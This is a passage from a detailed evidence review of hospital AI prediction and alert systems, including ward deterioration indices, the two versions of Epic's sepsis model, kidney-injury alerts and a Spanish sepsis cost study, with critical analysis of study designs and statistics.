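Deaths fell by a similar amount in a later staggered rollout. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) covers 164,761 ward admissions at three South Korean hospitals. The software, DeepCARS, uses four routine vital signs to predict cardiac arrest within 24 hours. While it was in use, the rate of cardiac arrest on the wards was 21% lower (adjusted rate ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.96) and deaths in hospital were 15% lower (0.85, 0.79 to 0.90).

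Deaths are a better measure here than cardiac arrests on the ward. If an alert sends a patient to the ICU and the patient's heart stops there, the ward has one fewer arrest but the patient is no better off. A decision not to attempt resuscitation can also lower the number of arrests counted. With only three hospitals, though, a change at one could have a large effect on either result.

Another Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), reports larger benefits from a much weaker comparison. The researchers divided 2,906 patients who triggered an alert into two groups. The "guided" group was the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, and the "usual care" group was the rest. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of the guided group and 2.07% of the usual care group.

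This design favours the alert even if the alert has no effect. Patients join the guided group only if they go without an arrest until staff respond, so an arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone has reassessed the patient, counts against usual care. The percentages correspond to about 15 arrests in the guided group and 31 in the usual-care group, so about 15 such early arrests would be enough to explain the whole difference.

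### RWJBarnabas: an automatic call to the response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the widely used Epic records system. The software recalculates the index every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. When a patient reaches the highest-risk category, the software automatically notifies the rapid-response team, without a remote nurse screening the alert first. That category starts at a score of 60, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*.

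Nahass and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, July 2026) compared outcomes for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the system went live. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and that the odds of dying in hospital were 18% lower after adjustment for risk.

From a starting death rate of 23.1%, an 18% reduction in the odds of death corresponds to a rate of about 19.8%, which is 14% lower. The adjusted fall is about 3.3 percentage points, compared with a raw fall of 4.5. Differences between the earlier and later patients account for the rest.

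The response team attended 37.5% of high-risk stays after the change, up from 25.3%, or about 12 more in every 100. If those extra visits produced the entire adjusted benefit, the team saved one life for every three or four of them. That would be a remarkable success rate, but the team may also have arrived sooner for patients it would have seen anyway.

Besides changing the software, the hospitals trained staff. They also standardised their response teams so that a full team was available at all hours, a co-author told Southwick (2026) in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*. Better-staffed teams could have saved lives without any algorithm. The group was also finishing its move to the Epic records system, which it expected to complete in October 2024. If staff were still learning the new system in the earlier period, care then may have been unusually poor. RWJBarnabas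 Health attributes the benefit to the programme as a whole, and the study's senior author credits "the partnership around the algorithm".

There is other evidence that the index was not the main reason for the result. Edelson (2024) compared the Epic index with five other scores and found it less accurate than the much simpler National Early Warning Score. At their high-risk thresholds, the median warning before the event was one hour for the Epic index and eight hours for the simpler score.

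Transfers to the ICU did not rise significantly in New Jersey, but the co-author told Southwick that patients now get there sooner. If the same patients are arriving earlier in their illness, admissions need not increase, though each patient may stay longer.

An earlier study of the same index had a better design but did not focus on deaths. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* examined four general medicine units at one academic hospital from January 2021 to November 2022. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be almost alike except that only one triggered alerts, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is good evidence of an effect. This design can only measure the effect on patients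 near the threshold, not on the sickest ones.

The study counted response-team calls, ICU transfers and cardiac arrests as escalations of care. Escalations were less common with the alerts, which the study treated as an improvement. The New Jersey system, however, was supposed to work by increasing response-team calls.

### New York and Toronto: comparison wards

Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 adults on four medical-surgical units at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, in which researchers counted escalation of care as a success. For one group, the software sent alerts to the patients' nurses and doctors or to a rapid-response team of ICU doctors, while for the other it generated alerts without sending them. Patients whose care teams received the alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated, and the hospital also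 reports that they were significantly less likely to die.

Hidden alerts are a good way to find comparable patients because the same model flags patients in both groups. But nobody randomised the patients or units, and there were only four units. The rise in escalations shows that staff responded to the alerts, but not that the extra care was necessary.

*Clinical evaluation of a machine learning-based early warning system for patient deterioration* (Verma et al., 2024) examined CHARTwatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The study included 13,649 general-medicine admissions from before and after the hospital introduced the alerts and, as a comparison group, 8,470 admissions to specialist services that did not use the system. An equal fall in deaths in both groups would probably mean that something other than CHARTwatch was responsible.

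In general medicine, where CHARTwatch was in use, deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00). In the comparison group they fell from 2.1% to 1.9%, a relative risk of 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28). These results don't establish that deaths fell only where CHARTwatch was in use. The first relative risk divided by the second is 0.83, with an interval from about 0.52 to 1.32, so deaths may have fallen much more in general medicine than in the comparison group, or no more at all.

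Leaving out palliative deaths could bias the result in the same way as leaving out patients with do-not-resuscitate orders in the CONCERN trial. In Kaiser's study, fewer patients died without a palliative care referral, which suggests that alerts can lead to more palliative care. The study still counted deaths after such referrals.

### Virginia: patients who changed beds

The University of Virginia tested a passive display in a randomised trial on an 85-bed cardiology and heart surgery ward. J. Randall Moorman, who led the HeRO trial, helped write the protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021). Like HeRO, the software estimated risk from bedside-monitor data.

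Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and Clark published the trial's results in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. The trial assigned 10,422 hospital visits, in clusters, to beds with or without the display. The groups did not differ in the primary outcome, the number of hours free of death, cardiac arrest, emergency surgery, emergency intubation (putting in a breathing tube) or emergency transfer to the ICU. Among patients who had one of these events, those with the display had more event-free hours, but the difference was not statistically significant.

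The model did identify patients who needed more care. Those with a large spike in their score stayed in hospital for an average of 6.8 days, twice as long as the others.

However, staff moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, and they tended to move sicker patients into those beds. The analysis covered these patients only until they moved. Randomisation can't keep groups comparable if staff then remove the sickest patients from one of them.

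Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, and 50 in each would deteriorate without the display. In the first group, the display prevents 10 of these events, leaving 40. In the other group, nurses notice 15 of the 50 getting worse and move them to beds with the display. The analysis doesn't count what happens to those 15 after the move, so it records only 35 events. The display then looks slightly harmful, with 40 events against 35, even though it prevented a fifth of the events in its group.

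The investigators could instead count patients in the group they were first assigned to. That keeps the randomised groups intact, but some patients assigned to the group without the display will have been exposed to it, which makes any benefit look smaller. The best solution is to prevent the moves or randomise whole wards that rarely exchange patients. Both are difficult in a busy hospital, and it would be hard to justify keeping a sick patient out of a particular bed for the sake of a trial.

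The trial therefore gives no evidence that the display helped, and only weak evidence that such displays don't work. The moves suggest that staff thought the display was useful, unless those beds had some other advantage.

### The randomised trials together

Randomised evidence on ward alerts has grown only a little. Mann and colleagues found one randomised trial among 46 publications up to mid-2020. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found 28 trials of any kind of monitoring or alert outside the ICU, but only nine met their strict definition of digital surveillance. They judged one of the nine to be at low risk of bias and three, including the Virginia trial, at high risk.

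They divided the systems into rule-based alerts, predictive models and continuous monitoring of vital signs. A network meta-analysis then compared the three types indirectly, using each type's results against standard care. The table gives odds ratios with 95% credible intervals. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths or transfers than with standard care.

| | Death in hospital or within 30 days | Unplanned ICU transfer |
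|---|---|---|
| Rule-based alerts | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

None of these results shows a clear benefit or harm. On a ward where 3% of patients die, the interval for predictive models corresponds to death rates from about 1.9% to 6.7%, which includes both a benefit as large as the one Kaiser reported and a serious harm.

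There is also no evidence that predictive models do better than simple rules. The odds ratio for death with a model rather than a rule was 1.34 (0.41 to 4.11), and for ICU transfer it was 0.79 (0.32 to 1.94). Both comparisons are indirect because Yin and colleagues found no trial that compared the two directly on these outcomes. The Thai emergency-department trial did compare a model with a rule, but it was too small to measure an effect on deaths.

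The mortality analysis includes six trials with 13,716 observations. If all 10,422 visits in the Virginia trial were included, they make up about three quarters of the total. The estimate for predictive models would then depend heavily on a trial in which bed moves could have hidden a benefit.

The main analysis leaves out two large trials with more favourable results. SCREEN counted deaths in hospital up to 90 days, and adding it moved the odds ratio for rule-based alerts to 0.86 (0.53 to 1.41). CONCERN included both wards and ICUs, and found more ICU transfers but fewer deaths. This is one reason Yin and colleagues do not rank the systems by their effect on transfers, since more transfers can mean either that patients got worse or that staff acted sooner.

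They found no clear effect on hospital stay either. The average stay with predictive models was 0.99 times as long as with standard care (confidence interval 0.47 to 2.08). For CONCERN, they report a corrected ratio of 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99), or a 4% shorter stay, which is less than half the 8.6% reduction implied by the preprint's figures.

Much larger trials would be needed to show whether deterioration alerts reduce deaths. Yin and colleagues calculated that detecting a 20% relative reduction in deaths from continuous monitoring would take about 8,300 patients, but the trials they could combine had 927. For ICU transfers, 22,600 patients were needed and the trials had 1,177.

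## The Epic Sepsis Model and kidney-injury alerts: why a prediction may not help

Epic, which makes the Epic Deterioration Index, also supplies a sepsis model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Its history shows that a model can do well in testing and still give staff little new information. Kidney-injury alerts are correct almost by definition, yet a large randomised trial found no overall benefit from them.

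### Wide adoption, then an outside test

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals began using it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the company built the model from data on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

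In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, using a threshold of 6. The AUROC was 0.63. The table is calculated from the published counts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and its positive predictive value was 12%. Of the 843 patients it correctly flagged, all but 183 had received antibiotics promptly anyway.

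Epic responded that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, who "otherwise might have been missed", according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is a fair point, but staff would have had to deal with 6,971 alerts to find them, about 38 for each of the 183.

The model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Results varied greatly between hospitals. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several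 illnesses, and intensive care units have many such patients.

### Where the higher figure came from

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis and timed its onset. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign inconsistently. It timed the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh objects to Epic's definition because it matters less to hospitals and patients, but he does not call the analysis faulty.

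The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use. They also left out scores that crossed the threshold only after a clinician had intervened.

Those late scores can be very accurate without being useful, because the model's inputs include clinicians' actions. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so when a doctor suspected sepsis and started treatment, the score rose and the alert reflected a suspicion the doctor already had.

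A hypothetical example shows how much accuracy this can produce. Doctors order blood cultures for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of those 100 have sepsis. Of the other 900, nine have it. A model that flagged every patient with a culture order would have a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 93%. Its AUROC would be 0.85, higher than Epic reported, yet doctors would learn nothing new from it. Before the cultures were ordered, the model would have no information, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

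### Accuracy before treatment began

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version of Epic's model for this problem. They used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each with a different set of scores. They took the earliest order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign of treatment. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, this order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

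| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all the stays involved sepsis, so in the last row the alerts did no better than picking patients at random.

However, the test put the model at a disadvantage. The published percentages imply roughly 14,000 to 16,000 false alerts in every row, which suggests that each analysis counted all the scores of patients without sepsis. These patients typically stayed more than three days, which gave them time to reach a high score, while many septic patients had only a few hours before treatment. This difference could push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the model had some predictive value hour by hour.

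Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. It could not rely on doctors' orders because it did not include them, yet its AUROC still fell from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment. Much of the drop in Epic's model therefore probably came from having less data early in the stay and from the design of the test. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the simple one 0.09, and the extra loss best fits reliance on doctors' actions. Blood cultures seem to matter most. With only the scores from before a culture order, the AUROC of Epic's model was 0.53, compared with 0.61 for scores from before an order for fluids.

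The alert came late for most of the patients it identified. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model.

One before-and-after study reported that the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues consider the study at high risk of bias because its patients were identified through billing codes and because greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases.

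### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that uses decision trees and that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the original.

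Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, each of which had trained it locally. They also changed the cutoff for predictions from the time a patient met the sepsis criteria to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that came earlier.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
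| AUROC before staff showed suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over staff, true alerts only | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The original version reached only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version is clearly better, and its accuracy barely depends on what doctors have already ordered.

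The model's alerts were live during the study. As with COMPOSER, they could have increased the number of recorded sepsis cases by prompting cultures and antibiotics, which would make the model look better than it was. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the second version of Epic's model silently on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. When they used only scores from before the first lactate order, it fell to 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the mix of patients had probably changed too. The evidence that Epic's model picks up treatment clinicians have already started therefore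 applies mainly to the first version, although the second still uses records of medicines and procedures.

Sepsis remains hardest to predict in intensive care. For sepsis within the next eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in ICUs. In an emergency department, the model has to separate people with sprained ankles from people in shock. Nearly everyone in an ICU has abnormal measurements, so those measurements are much less useful for identifying the patients who will develop sepsis.

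An alert that comes before the formal onset of sepsis may still be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic's second version is trained to predict. At Mass General Brigham, that version gave a median warning of 3.4 hours at a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alerts. If those patients resembled the eight cases, the typical alert would have come more than three hours after clinicians wanted to treat. However, eight cases is a small sample, and clinicians may act sooner when reading a tidy summary than they would on a busy shift. Wong and colleagues also found that true alerts usually came before staff had placed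 any order.

Neither evaluation measured whether patients did better. Both leave that to further research.

### An alert with a pharmacist attached

The best evidence that an Epic sepsis alert can help comes from a randomised trial of the first version. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, ran the trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, from August to December 2019. In one group, an alert put a flag in the patient's record and sent a message to the department's pharmacist. The other group received standard care.

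In *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*, Cheney describes how the pharmacist read the chart and spoke with the clinician in charge. If they suspected sepsis, the pharmacist sped up the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids.

| Outcome | Standard care (313 patients) | Alert and pharmacist (285 patients) | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.039 |
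| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |

Similar proportions of patients in the two groups received fluids and antibiotics, so the faster treatment did not come from treating more people. Neither length of stay (p = 0.124) nor deaths in hospital (p = 0.086) differed significantly, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *Sepsis notification system monitored by pharmacists improves patient outcomes*.

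It is easy to believe that patients received antibiotics faster. Tarabichi told Cheney that the time between ordering an antibiotic and delivering it was shorter with the system. Although a prediction cannot shorten that step, a pharmacist can do so by choosing and preparing the drug.

The gain of 1.6 days is harder to explain by earlier antibiotics alone. Dutta and colleagues cite a 4% increase in mortality for each hour of delay. If 10% of patients die, treating everyone 42 minutes sooner would prevent about 0.3 deaths per 100 patients, which would add less than a tenth of a day to the average time alive and out of hospital. The 1.6 days is a difference between medians, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap between them is wide. The pharmacist may have improved care in other ways, or chance may have enlarged the result, as often happens in trials of this size.

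A mediocre model can still be useful if someone is assigned to respond to its alerts. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis that staff have not noticed. A very good model flags 80 of them, but busy staff act on only a fifth of its alerts, so 16 patients get earlier treatment. A weaker model flags 50, but a pharmacist acts on four fifths of its alerts, so 40 get earlier treatment. The pharmacist also spares the doctors most of the false alerts. With a positive predictive value of 12%, as in Michigan, the pharmacist would check about eight charts for each case of sepsis.

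Taj and colleagues similarly conclude from nine studies of AI alerts and other decision support that the benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and what they do with it as on the model's accuracy. The Cleveland trial fits that view but can't prove it, because it didn't test the flag alone, or a pharmacist looking for sepsis without it.

### Kidney-injury alerts: correct but no help

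Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors usually diagnose it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Software can apply the same rule to laboratory results as they arrive. The alert then detects a condition that the patient already has by definition, so predictive accuracy hardly matters.

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested such an alert in a double-blind randomised trial. The trial's data page, *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), reports 6,030 patients at four teaching and two non-teaching hospitals. As soon as the software detected the injury, it randomised the patient and either alerted the clinicians or sent no alert.

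Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without died, needed dialysis or had their kidney injury worsen. The NHS summary of the trial gives a relative risk of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The trial therefore rules out a relative reduction of more than about 7%, or 1.5 fewer patients per 100, as few trials of alerts have.

The clinicians did respond to the alerts. Physician's Weekly reports slightly more urine tests, more creatinine measurements and more written diagnoses of kidney injury. But these steps do not themselves treat the injury, and the alert came with no advice on treatment.

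### How seriously to take the deaths

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. If the alerts caused this difference, they led to one extra death for every 14 patients who had them.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the two hospitals had 800 patients between them, for example, a gap of 7 percentage points would have a confidence interval of about 2.5 to 11.5 points and a p value near 0.002. Across ten independent subgroups, the chance of at least one result that extreme would be about 2%.

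There are stronger reasons to doubt that the alerts caused the extra deaths. The recorded changes in care were small, and none looks large enough to cause 7 extra deaths per 100 patients. There were also only two hospitals, so something particular to one of them could account for much of the difference. Later research has not found a general increase in deaths. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 studies with 38,644 patients and found a relative risk of death of 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03), with no significant difference between randomised and other studies. The trial does not establish that the alerts kill patients, but a small non-teaching hospital that installs one should watch its death rate closely.

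Dialysis is a more consistent concern. In the studies that Chen and colleagues combined, patients with alerts were 16% more likely to receive it (5% to 28%), or about 9 more per 1,000. Specialists also saw more of these patients. The extra dialysis may have been unnecessary, or patients without alerts may have missed dialysis they needed. Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

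As with sepsis, non-randomised studies of kidney alerts have had more favourable results than randomised trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients. The three earlier randomised trials were less favourable, and two of them had signs of harm in a subgroup. Surgical patients needed more dialysis in one trial, and patients at non-teaching hospitals died more often in the other. Because these subgroups were different, the second finding doesn't confirm the first.

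Alerts that recommend something specific may work better. When Chen and colleagues looked only at studies that paired the alert with advice or a set of care steps, the risk that the injury would get worse was 15% lower (7% to 23%). Some of those studies were not randomised. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in about 5,000 patients taking drugs that can damage the kidneys. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that clinicians stopped more of the drugs when they had the alert, and that one subgroup of patients did better. Subgroup results need caution, whether they show benefit or harm.

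### Telling one kind of failure from another

A correct alert can fail to help a patient because it comes too late, or because staff already know about the problem, ignore the alert, have no effective treatment to give, or give a harmful one in response. These failures need different remedies, and a trial that reports only deaths cannot show which of them occurred.

A hospital can tell most of these reasons apart using records it already keeps. If most patients with true alerts already have cultures or antibiotics on order, a better-designed message won't help. If staff seldom open the alerts, the hospital should check how many are false and who receives them. If staff respond and order more tests but patients do no better, as with the kidney alerts, treatment is probably what's missing. To detect harm, the hospital also has to follow patients with false alerts, whom the COMPOSER study left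 out.

### False alerts and alert fatigue

The usual accuracy figures understate how many false alerts staff receive, because they count each stay once. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of counting in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston.

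| | One score per stay | Repeated hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The left-hand column uses each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis, or from the whole stay if the patient never developed it. For the right-hand column, Tuttle and colleagues checked every hour whether a patient had recently crossed the threshold and whether sepsis followed within eight hours. One patient whose score stays high all day can therefore add many false alerts to the count. A hospital would not send a new message each time, so the 24 to 1 ratio is closer to what a nurse would see on a constantly updated screen than to the number of calls.

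Wong and colleagues found similar ratios with local training. Staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the hospital, to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours, but this can suppress correct alerts. A patient may trigger a false alert on arrival and develop sepsis seven hours later, while alerts are still muted. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC of the hourly checks fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Wong and colleagues found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

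These figures measure the burden of alerts, not whether staff respond less as false alerts accumulate. Doctors in the Vanderbilt ICU trial responded to most sepsis alerts, but this is partial evidence because the figure covers only the first alert for each patient.

In Cleveland, Tarabichi told Cheney that nobody reported alert fatigue and that the pharmacists felt little extra time pressure. The flag did not interrupt anyone's work, which probably helped. But the trial lasted only five months, and staff can start to skim past alerts without reporting it. A better test would track monthly the share of alerts staff open and how quickly they act on the true ones.

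## Costs: the BIAlert-Sepsis study and the economic models

An alert that gets patients treated before they become very ill may shorten their hospital stay, and the savings might exceed the cost of the software. Most published estimates come from models that assume this effect. In *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis*, Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026) instead used records from Son Llàtzer, a 450-bed public hospital in Mallorca with an 18-bed ICU.

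Since spring 2019 the hospital has used BIAlert-Sepsis, a machine-learning system that estimates the risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours and alerts staff through the electronic record. According to IdISBa, the local health research institute that helped develop it, the system uses more than 70 variables and updates every 30 minutes. The hospital already had a special sepsis protocol, introduced in 2006, and a rule-based alert, introduced in 2011.

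### Son Llàtzer before and after

The BIAlert-Sepsis study is a retrospective before-and-after study, although its title includes the word "prospective". It compares patients from January 2011 to March 2019 with patients from April 2019 to June 2024, excluding the pandemic months from March 2020 to October 2022.

| | Before (6,168 sepsis patients) | With BIAlert-Sepsis (1,871 sepsis patients) |
|---|---|---|
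| Admitted to an ICU | 34.4% | 30.4% |
| Mean ICU stay | 12.2 days | 11.85 days |
| Mean ward stay | 15.4 days | 14.81 days |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Mean cost per patient | €26,517 | €24,630 |

All of these differences except the one in readmissions were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Sepsis patients made up 3.5% of admissions in both periods and had about the same number of failing organs, so there is no sign that the alert added milder cases, as may have happened at Cape Regional.

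Giglio and colleagues calculated costs by multiplying each patient's bed days by the regional health service's 2025 daily tariffs, which were €2,094 for the ICU and between €1,092 and €1,394 for a ward. They used the same prices for every year, so inflation cannot distort the comparison. But their "cost" is a weighted count of bed days rather than a figure from the hospital's accounts.

The ICU stays in the table must be averages for only the patients who went to the ICU, because the tariffs would otherwise give a mean cost above €40,000. Averaged over all sepsis patients, time in the ICU fell from about 4.2 days to 3.6, and about four fifths of that fall came from fewer admissions.

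Earlier treatment might have kept those patients out of intensive care. Staff might also have become stricter about admissions or had fewer free beds. Giglio and colleagues argue that access to care did not worsen, since readmissions did not rise and a separate analysis of the hospital's sepsis protocol found no increase in deaths. Their own study did not measure mortality, so it cannot rule out that some stays were shorter because patients died sooner. It also did not measure time to antibiotics, which would have shown whether the alert sped up treatment.

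### How a 7% fall became 26%

The mean cost fell by 7.1%, but Giglio and colleagues report an adjusted fall of 26.1%. They used a regression in which each factor raises or lowers the expected cost by a fixed percentage. The factors were the study period, age, sex, ICU admission and readmission, limits on treatment, organ failure, calendar month and year. When they left out the two ICU factors, because the alert might itself reduce ICU use, the estimated fall was 31.1%.

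Most of the change in the result comes from adjusting for calendar year, as the groups were very similar in age and illness. The regression estimates that costs rose by 4.7% a year for reasons unrelated to the alert, and the average patient in the later period arrived about seven years after the average patient in the earlier one. That compounds to about 38%, so the regression compares the observed cost in the later period with an expected cost much higher than that of the earlier period.

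A time-series analysis in the same paper found the opposite trend. Before BIAlert-Sepsis, the mean cost was falling by €129 a quarter (p = 0.001), or about 2% a year. The table shows roughly what each trend implies, ignoring all other factors.

| Trend without the alert | Expected mean cost | Observed cost of €24,630 compared with expected |
|---|---|---|
| No change | €26,517 | 7% lower |
| Up 4.7% a year, as in the regression | About €36,600 | 33% lower |
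| Down €129 a quarter, as in the time series | About €22,900 | 8% higher |

If costs had kept falling as they did before 2019, patients in the later period would have cost less than they did. This does not mean the alert raised costs, because the pandemic interrupted the decline and it could not have continued forever. But the adjusted saving depends almost entirely on which trend the analyst assumes.

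Giglio and colleagues do not reconcile the two trends. Inflation cannot explain the rise in the regression, because costs were in constant prices. The problem is probably that calendar year and study period overlap almost completely, because every patient before 2019 is in one group and every patient after 2019 is in the other. The regression could therefore fit the data about equally well with a steep rise in costs and a large effect of the alert, or with little of either. It also fits a single trend to the years before and after a pandemic that changed costs abruptly. Giglio and colleagues call the 26.1% estimate conservative, but it is more than three times the observed fall in the hospital's costs.

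The time series is a better guide. In it, costs dropped immediately by €1,550 per patient when the alert went live (95% confidence interval from a drop of €3,125 to a rise of €24, p = 0.05). The trend did not clearly change before the pandemic (p = 0.39), although eleven months of data is too little to measure a trend well. Costs jumped by more than €5,000 when the pandemic began.

After the pandemic, the mean cost fell by nearly €2,000 a quarter. Much of this was probably a return to normal, because the fall could not continue at that pace: the cost would reach zero in just over three years. Giglio and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the alert's effect from the hospital's recovery, and say they could find no comparable hospital to use as a control. They conclude that care improved overall and that the alert may have contributed.

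### What an empty bed saves

Even if the alert did shorten stays, the hospital would save less than €2,094 for each ICU day avoided. That tariff is an average cost, which spreads the cost of running the unit over all its bed days. The hospital would save only the marginal cost, the amount by which spending falls when a patient leaves a day earlier. Most ICU costs are fixed in the short run, because the hospital pays for the nurses, doctors, equipment and building whether or not a bed is occupied. Only spending on items such as drugs, tests and disposable supplies falls with the number of patients.

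Suppose that 20% of the tariff is variable. This share is only an illustration and does not come from the study.

| After a patient leaves one day earlier | Change in hospital spending |
|---|---|
| The bed stays empty and staffing is unchanged | Falls by €419 |
| Another patient uses the bed | About the same |
| The hospital closes the bed permanently and cuts staff | Falls by up to €2,094 per day |

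The middle row can still be the best outcome, because a patient who would have waited in the emergency department gets an ICU bed, or a surgeon does not have to cancel an operation. But neither benefit lowers the hospital's costs. Who gains also depends on how the hospital is paid. A hospital that insurers pay by the day loses income when a bed stays empty, which is why longer stays could count as profit in the HeRO analysis.

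Son Llàtzer treats about 700 sepsis patients a year, so the whole fall in ICU use would free about 420 bed days, or slightly more than one bed. Closing that bed would be hard because the freed days would be spread unevenly over the year, and an ICU needs enough staff for its busiest days.

### The 528% return

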